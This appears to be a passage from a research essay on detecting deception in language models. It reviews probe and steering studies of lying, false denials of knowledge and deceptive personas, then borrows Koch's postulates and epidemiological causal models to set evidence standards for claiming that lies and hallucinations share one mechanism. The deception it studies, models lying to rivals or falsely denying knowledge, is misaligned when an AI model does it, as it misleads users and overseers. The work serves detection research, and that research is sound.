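Some researchers have inferred several mechanisms from poor transfer between kinds of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B using pairs of prompts, one asking for honesty and one for deception. The same factual statement followed both prompts, with its last few tokens removed so that the probes had no information about whether the full statement was true. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, but because only the prompts differed within a pair, the probes could also be detecting a description of a deceptive speaker.

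The standard probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten datasets. It did best on a game in which the prompt asks for lies, and worst on questions that put pressure on the model to deny something it knows. The researchers also trained probes with prompts about specific kinds of deception. When they picked the best of these for each dataset, the average rose from 0.689 to 0.797, and the lowest score from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best probe after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, but chance doesn't explain all of it. The probe that did best on half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

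Natarajan and colleagues attribute the differences to several deceptive mechanisms, and treat groups of probes with similar scores as detecting the same mechanism. They acknowledge that they lack strong causal evidence separating the kinds of deception from a general signal of intent. Probes trained on the datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so nearly every dataset contains a difference between deceptive and honest replies that a probe can detect. The question is why a probe trained on one kind of example misses that difference in other datasets.

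*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates one possible reason. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be tracking either. A probe that tracks the required answer will rank the true values backwards when the model faces rivals, because the two are then always opposite.

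Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game, until it lied to rivals every time. Probes trained only on interactions with allies then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when the model faced rivals. Probes trained on both groups reached 1.000 on the same activity. The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, including labelled ones from interactions with rivals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reason for the improvement. But it does show that the first probes didn't fail because the truth was missing from the model's activity.

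In another experiment, Jayabahu tested two probes on identical games played by Llama-3.1-8B. Both probes scored perfectly on allies, but on rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The model's mechanism can't explain that difference, because both probes were applied to the same runs. So when a probe trained on one kind of lie fails on another, the two kinds may still have the same mechanism.

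The experiments don't establish belief either. Since the prompt states the secret value, a successful probe may be detecting information copied from the prompt, and Jayabahu didn't test whether the model uses that information.

### Knowledge and deceptive roles

Al Zami and colleagues looked separately for two parts of a lie, knowing the truth and playing a deceptive role. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct play 12 deceptive and 13 honest characters, and took the difference in average activity between the two groups as a persona direction. To find a knowledge direction, they asked the model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial of knowledge into every reply, so the knowledge direction couldn't depend on the reply's wording.

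The hardest lies in Liars' Bench are denials of knowledge, in which a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question that it has shown it can answer. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies were denials, compared with 135 of 2,000 honest answers. Flagging every denial as a lie gives an AUROC of 0.916, and some random directions did about as well. To remove this cue, the researchers compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials.

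They ran similar tests on three other models. The table gives the AUROC of the knowledge direction and of the best persona direction. The last column shows the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

| Model | Knowledge direction | Best persona direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
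| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.550 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction beats the random limit in three models, though only narrowly in Qwen. Gemma's test included only 34 lies, too few to support a firm conclusion. Overall, the results are decent evidence that a model's activity can differ between a false denial and an honest one with the same words. But the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the questions.

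Neither direction seems specific to lying. A knowledge signal should also be present when the model knows an answer and gives it honestly. Adding the persona direction in role-play scenarios cut disclosure of a hidden fact from 0.48 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the replies also took on the manner of the deceptive characters. The direction may therefore affect honesty only by changing how the model speaks.

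Lying could still have its own mechanism if the model organizes these shared parts in a distinctive way when it lies. People whistle and speak with the same lungs, tongue and lips, but coordinate them differently. A lie might likewise combine ordinary steps: the model retrieves the truth, represents a reason to mislead, suppresses the truth and produces a plausible alternative. The model would also retrieve the truth when it answers honestly, and produce plausible alternatives when it guesses or writes fiction.

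We can test this account. If it is right, the model should name Sydney or Melbourne but avoid Canberra when it lies about Australia's capital. Suppose researchers then patch in activity that makes the model name Sydney when it answers honestly. If its lies depend on the answer it retrieves as true, it should now avoid "Sydney" when lying, and may even answer "Canberra". If it lies by naming a famous city, it will keep answering "Sydney".

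### What a shared direction leaves open

Neither a shared direction nor a failed probe settles whether two kinds of fabrication have the same mechanism. Instructed fabrication might begin with heads that process the instruction, and spontaneous fabrication with parts that represent what the model would gain. If both then change the activity along one direction, steering against that direction will suppress both. Luikham's results are compatible with this arrangement, and also with a mechanism that is the same from start to finish.

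Researchers would have to intervene at an earlier step to tell these apart. If switching off the heads that read the instruction stops instructed fabrication but leaves spontaneous fabrication unchanged, the two mechanisms share only their later steps. If adjusting one early part within its ordinary range stops both, they share more of the mechanism.

### One mechanism for lies and hallucinations

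A mechanism that withholds the truth can't explain a hallucination that comes from ignorance, because the model doesn't know the truth. If lies and such hallucinations share a mechanism, it must therefore do something other than withhold the truth.

Lying may use the part of a model that supplies plausible answers, but that part is probably not specific to lying. A model that is lying and a model that is guessing may both name Sydney as Australia's capital because it is a well-known Australian city. The same part would probably also help the model write fiction, make up quiz options and guess correctly, so it would be a mechanism for plausible answers, whether true or false.

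A more interesting candidate is whatever keeps a model's assertions in line with its own information. If this constraint is weak, the model might contradict something it knows or assert something it doesn't know. Strengthening the constraint should then have a different effect on each kind of false answer:

| False answer | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Lie | The true answer |
| Invention from ignorance | An admission of ignorance |
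| Slip | The true answer |
| Misinformation | No change |

False answers that come from misinformation should remain, because the model's own information supports the error. A part that removed all four kinds of false answer would be doing something else, perhaps making the model refuse to answer.

Researchers could use only lies to find a part of the model that contributes to lying, then test whether it also affects invented answers. Suppose adjusting that part turns 80 of 100 lies into true answers but only five of 100 invented answers into admissions of ignorance. The part would then contribute to lying but very little to hallucination. If the adjustment also turned 70 of the invented answers into admissions, rather than five, without making the model refuse questions it can answer, a common mechanism would be much more plausible.

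One version of this idea is over-compliance, in which the model satisfies a request at the expense of the truth. Gao and colleagues propose it as the cause of hallucination. It would easily explain instructed lies. Spontaneous deception is harder to explain this way, because a user who asks an honest question gets a misleading reply. A defender could answer that the model is complying with the scenario in the system prompt instead of with the user. The defender would then have to specify before the experiment whose wishes the model will satisfy, since otherwise over-compliance could explain an honest answer as easily as a lie.

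## What would show that one mechanism is the only one

If researchers find a part of a model that helps produce both lies and invented answers, they can fairly say they have found *a* mechanism for false statements. Calling it *the* mechanism would mean that nothing else produces those statements, and a successful experiment on one part isn't enough to show that. Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem since the nineteenth century, when they began to trace diseases to single microbes.

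### One microbe for each disease

Before then, physicians explained most diseases with long lists of influences. In *Defining Neglected Disease*, Broadbent quotes the anatomist Jacob Henle, who complained in 1844 that the handbooks blamed almost every disease on the same poor housing, liquor, hunger and anxiety. Henle thought this was about as scientific as teaching that bodies fall because ropes break.

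Henle's student Robert Koch looked for one microbe behind each disease. The tests that Koch used became the Henle-Koch postulates, which Ross and Woodward (2016) discuss in *Koch's postulates* in roughly this form:

1. The microbe occurs in every case of the disease.
2. It doesn't occur in other diseases, or harmlessly in healthy bodies.
3. After researchers isolate it and grow it repeatedly in pure culture, it can cause the disease in a healthy animal.

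A part of a model would pass similar tests if it were active in every false answer of some class and in no other answers, and if activating it in an otherwise truthful run produced a falsehood of that class.

Koch's experiments on anthrax tested rival causes as well as the one he favoured. Animals that he injected with pure cultures of anthrax spores always died of the disease. Mice that received decaying blood from healthy animals nearly always stayed well, and bacilli that looked almost identical to the anthrax ones never caused anthrax. Other researchers had produced anthrax with blood that seemed to contain no bacilli, but Koch explained that the blood contained spores nobody had noticed. Likewise, a false statement that seems to lack the proposed mechanism may come from that mechanism in a form that the search missed.

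Koch had to abandon part of his second postulate after learning that people can carry cholera bacteria without becoming ill, as Evans (2022) recounts in *How to gain evidence for causation in disease and therapeutic intervention*. He could not test the third for cholera, because no animal was known to catch it. A microbe can also meet all three postulates without causing the disease. According to *The Human Vaginal Bacterial Biota and Bacterial Vaginosis*, Edward Rosenow fulfilled the postulates for a streptococcus as the cause of polio, which is a viral disease. Even a pure culture can contain a second cause. Evans points out that cholera bacteria produce their toxin only when a certain virus has infected them. Researchers face the same risk when they copy activity from a run that produced a false statement into one that produced a true statement, since they may copy more than the part they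 have in mind.

Ross and Woodward argue that the first two postulates depend on an empirical assumption that each disease has only one microbial cause and each microbe causes only one disease. This was true of anthrax and several other diseases that Koch studied, and it made their causes much easier to find. A single case of a disease without the suspected microbe rules that microbe out if the disease has only one microbial cause. If it can have several, the case shows only that something else caused the disease that time.

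Researchers who assume that all invented answers have one mechanism can rule out a rival by finding some answers it didn't produce. Suppose a rival part is inactive in 30 of 100 invented answers. If all 100 have one mechanism, the part produced none of them, but without that assumption it may have produced the other 70. Researchers who rule out rivals this way therefore can't use the lack of rivals as evidence that there is only one mechanism.

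### Causes with several components

Epidemiologists later turned to chronic diseases, such as heart disease, which are not caused by a single microbe. Kenneth Rothman proposed a model for these in 1976, and Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain it in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce the disease. Each condition is a component cause. A disease can have several sufficient causes, and the same component can belong to more than one of them.

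Their everyday example is a lamp, which lights up only if it has a working bulb, good wiring, power and a switch in the right position. We tend to call the switch the cause because it is usually the last thing to change, but after someone replaces a dead bulb, the bulb seems more important.

A necessary cause is a component of every sufficient cause. Showing that a part is necessary is not enough to show that it is the only mechanism. The attention head that fetches "Australia" may be necessary for the false answer "Sydney", but so is the computer's power supply. Requiring a part to be sufficient by itself is too strict, because no part of a model produces an answer without a prompt and the rest of the network. The claim that there is only one mechanism should instead mean that one organized set of parts explains, in every case, why the model gave a false answer rather than the alternative.

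Broadbent has a similar complaint about calling diseases "multifactorial". Almost everything in nature has many causes, so the label doesn't distinguish one disease from another. The older monocausal model distinguished diseases by defining each one by a single cause that is necessary for it and, in the right circumstances, sufficient. Other causes could still contribute. Tuberculosis requires a bacillus, for example, but whether an infected person becomes ill also depends on their immune system.

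Broadbent thinks medicine lost something when it stopped looking for such causes. Doctors used to attribute stomach ulcers to excess acid caused by stress or spicy food. When Robin Warren and Barry Marshall linked ulcers to a bacterium in the early 1980s, their colleagues were sceptical. Marshall responded by drinking a culture of it, developed gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining) and took antibiotics to clear the infection. Broadbent blames the scepticism on multifactorial thinking, which gave doctors no reason to expect one especially important cause. The bacterium doesn't cause every ulcer, and many people carry it without getting one, but finding it made a cure possible.

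Broadbent nevertheless defends only a relaxed version of the monocausal model. The "contrastive" model in *Cancers, viruses, and the contrastive model of disease* (Broadbent 2013) is meant to keep the older model's benefits while allowing a constellation of causes, instead of a single cause, to define a disease. Broadbent acknowledges a drawback. Doctors find it useful to group some cancers together although nobody knows or even suspects what constellation of causes they share, and the model wouldn't count such a group as a disease.

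Singling out one cause and treating the others as circumstances can also be arbitrary. Fuller, in *Universal etiology, multifactorial diseases and the constitutive model of disease classification*, points out that we could define tuberculosis as what the bacillus causes when the immune response is too weak, or as what a weak immune response causes when the bacillus is present. The two definitions are logically equivalent. If a false answer requires both part A and part B, calling A the mechanism and B a circumstance is similarly arbitrary, unless B does the same thing when the model gives the alternative answer.

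### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Researchers often express a cause's importance as the share of cases that would disappear without it. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

| | Don't drink alcohol | Drink alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Don't smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smoke | 4 | 12 |

Suppose all the differences reflect causal effects. If the people who both smoke and drink had never smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so smoking is responsible for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk alcohol, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol is responsible for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The shares add up to 142% because some of these cancers required both smoking and alcohol and count toward both shares.

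The shares of responsibility assigned to an effect's causes can add up to any total, with no upper limit. *The causal pie model* lists five things a lamp needs to shine, each 100% responsible, for a total of 500%.

Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute from the 1970s in which people overlooked this. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that much less than 40% was left over. The objection fails because the same cancer can be due to both smoking and asbestos. The 40% figure may still have been too high, but adding up the other shares couldn't show that.

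The share of false statements attributed to a mechanism also depends on which conditions vary. Some chickens develop yellow shanks, but only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will conclude that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible breed and feeds some of the birds white corn, will conclude that it comes from the diet. Two laboratories could similarly disagree about why a model invents answers. If one varies how familiar the names are and always uses the same prompt, it will attribute the invented answers to name recognition. If the other uses only unfamiliar names and varies how strongly the prompt demands an answer, it will attribute them to the pressure to respond. The model may invent answers only when the name is unfamiliar and the prompt presses for an answer.

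### A thousand false answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 false answers. Blocking part A removes 600 of them, blocking part B removes 500, and blocking both removes 800. B's share is 50%, so A's share of 60% does not limit everything else to 40%.

Let *c* be the number of false answers that need both A and B, and *d* the number for which either is enough. Blocking A removes the answers that need A but not B, plus *c*. Blocking B removes those that need B but not A, plus *c*. Adding the two results therefore counts *c* twice and leaves out *d*, which disappear only when both parts are off:

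600 + 500 = 800 + *c* − *d*

*c* − *d* = 300

The totals don't determine *c* or *d* separately. The two values could be 300 and 0, 500 and 200, or any pair in between with the same difference.

| Type of false answer | Block A | Block B | Block both | Number if *c* = 300 | Number if *c* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs A but not B | Removed | Remains | Removed | 300 | 100 |
| Needs B but not A | Remains | Removed | Removed | 200 | 0 |
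| Needs both | Removed | Removed | Removed | 300 | 500 |
| Either is enough | Remains | Remains | Removed | 0 | 200 |
| Needs neither | Remains | Remains | Remains | 200 | 200 |

The difference matters for the claim that A is behind all the false answers. If *c* is 300, B produces 200 of them without A, which refutes the claim. If *c* is 500, no answer depends on B alone, and A may have contributed to as many as 800.

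Epidemiologists draw a related distinction, which *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* credits to Greenland and Robins. Excess cases wouldn't have occurred without the factor, while etiologic cases are all those the factor contributed to. Blocking A reveals only the excess cases, so it can underestimate how many false answers A helped to produce.

Researchers can find *c* and *d* by recording which answers disappear under each block, not just how many. An answer that disappears only under the third block belongs to *d*. The 200 answers that remain under all three blocks need some other explanation. A third mechanism may produce them, or A and B may normally produce them while a backup takes over when both are off.

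Even a complete record doesn't determine how the parts are connected. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that several mechanisms are often compatible with the same effect in one individual. When an answer needs both A and B, A may act on the answer through B, or both may act separately on a later part. Researchers can block A while holding B at its original value. If the false answer returns, A works through B, and the two are stages of one mechanism. So the answers in *c* may be better evidence for a single mechanism than answers that need only one part.

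Blocking a part can also create falsehoods. Suppose the model had answered another 2,000 questions correctly, and blocking A makes 250 of those answers false. Although blocking A removes 600 of the original 1,000 false answers, the total falls only to 650, so anyone who compared the totals would credit A with removing 350. In rare cases, a false answer might disappear when researchers block either part alone but return when they block both, because blocking both damages the model. The equation above assumes that this never happens.

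Researchers also have to decide what counts as removing a false answer. If blocking A changes the model's answer about Australia's capital from "Sydney" to "Melbourne", the answer is still false. If the answer becomes "I don't know", the falsehood is gone, but a model that normally knows the capital should have said "Canberra". As with the hallucination neurons, researchers need to count correct, false and declined answers separately.

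### What a one-mechanism claim needs

Let M be the proposed mechanism, which may consist of many parts. The claim that M alone is responsible for a class of false statements needs five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| The researchers fixed the class, and what "nearly all" means, before testing M | They can save the claim only by excluding falsehoods that originally belonged to the class |
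| M accounts for a representative sample of the whole class | There are more exceptions than they had allowed for |
| M is necessary and sufficient under realistic interventions | The falsehoods persist without M and no backup explains why, or M operates normally in similar circumstances and the model tells the truth |
| The researchers tested rival mechanisms on the same answers | Blocking a rival removes falsehoods that don't depend on M |
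| M succeeds in new domains and models, as far as the claim extends | The falsehoods there come about by different steps |

Fuller shows why we have to define a class before claiming that it has only one cause. Smoking causes some coronary artery disease, but not all of it. We could define a new disease, CAD*, as coronary artery disease caused by smoking. Smoking would then be necessary for CAD*, and preventing smoking would prevent every case, but patients whose arteries had narrowed for other reasons would be no better off. Koch similarly redefined tuberculosis by its cause. The older definition, based on symptoms and damaged tissue, had included infections by other microbes. Redefining it was worthwhile because the new category helped doctors. But narrowing "invented answers" to those that M produces would only make it true by definition that M is the only mechanism behind them.

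Checking whether one mechanism accounts for all of a model's falsehoods takes a large sample. If a second mechanism produces 1% of them, a random sample of 100 falsehoods will miss it about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If it produces 3%, a sample of that size will still miss it about 5% of the time. The sample also has to be random. Researchers who look for a mechanism in confident errors and then test it on more confident errors may never find a different mechanism behind hesitant ones.

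The standard for sufficiency should be close to the one in the monocausal model. M should produce the falsehood under ordinary circumstances that wouldn't produce it by themselves. A true answer given while M is fully active is like a healthy carrier of cholera. It doesn't refute the claim if the researchers can identify what was missing, such as a question the model can't answer. But if they have to add a different missing condition for each exception, M explains much less than they claimed.

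A team that spends months finding the right way to intervene on M and one afternoon on a rival mechanism has not compared them fairly. One successful intervention is enough to show that a part can contribute, but a failed one may only mean that the method was wrong. When Koch tried to infect mice with anthrax through their ears, the mice rubbed and licked the material off. Injecting them at the base of the tail, which they couldn't reach, worked every time.

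The best tests are those for which rival explanations predict different results. Rothman and Greenland give the example of women who took estrogen and had higher rates of endometrial cancer. Either estrogen caused the cancer, or it caused bleeding that sent women to a doctor, who then found cancers that were already there. The early-detection explanation predicted the highest risk in women who had only just started taking estrogen. But recent use carried the same risk for long-term and short-term users, so early detection could explain only a small fraction of the cases. The causal explanation had predicted that risk would rise with longer use, so this comparison alone did more to refute early detection than to confirm that estrogen caused the cancer.

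The proposed mechanism has to transfer only to the models that researchers claim it explains. Finding a different mechanism in another model refutes the claim that it explains invented answers in language models generally, but not the claim that it explains them in one model. Finding different neurons isn't enough to refute the general claim, since these may carry out the same steps.

### Is one mechanism likelier because it is simpler?

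Someone might argue for a single mechanism without all this evidence:

1. One mechanism could explain false birthdays, false citations and false court rulings.
2. The alternative is a separate mechanism for each.
3. When two explanations fit the evidence equally well, the simpler one is more likely to be true.
4. So a single mechanism is more likely.

The third premise is not true in every field. A mechanic who sees 50 cars a year that won't start doesn't conclude they all have the same fault, because cars can fail in many ways. Koch's assumption of one microbe per disease worked because of facts about certain infections. We have less reason to expect a single mechanism in language models, since researchers have found backup parts and several working circuits for a single task. There are also many ways to be wrong, so errors may be more varied than correct answers.

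The argument also requires that the two explanations fit equally well and that we count the full complexity of each. A single mechanism that needs one special assumption for citations and another for court rulings may be no simpler than three mechanisms.

A better argument relies on prediction. Suppose researchers find M by studying false answers about birthdays, then block it in four other domains, and false answers become rarer in all four. If one mechanism is responsible everywhere, the chance of this result might be 90%. If each domain has its own mechanism, and M has a 20% chance of mattering in any other domain, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The result is then over 500 times more likely with one mechanism. The numbers are invented, but they show that a prediction that could easily have failed can strongly support a simple explanation. The comparison omits the possibility that every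 answer needs M. Blocking M would then also reduce false answers in all four domains, so researchers have to check that the model still gives correct answers.

The one-mechanism claim is worth testing early because it is simple, which makes it easier to refute than a claim about five mechanisms. Also, people who assume there are many causes may overlook an important one, as the history of ulcers shows.

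Defenders of a single mechanism can also point to errors that rise and fall together. Suppose that among 100 versions of a model, those that invent more birthdays also invent more citations. This would be unlikely if the two kinds of error were unrelated, so they probably have a common cause.

However, false statements can have a common cause without sharing a mechanism. On a freezing morning, the cold may stop some cars from starting by weakening their batteries and others by thickening their diesel, and a new battery won't help the second group. A training reward for guessing could likewise increase both invented birthdays and invented citations by changing different parts of the model. To test whether the two share a mechanism, researchers could block M in one trained version of the model while it answers. If both kinds of invention become rarer and correct answers don't, they share at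 least that part of their mechanism. If only the invented birthdays become rarer, and no backup is producing the citations in M's place, what the two have in common probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in the training.
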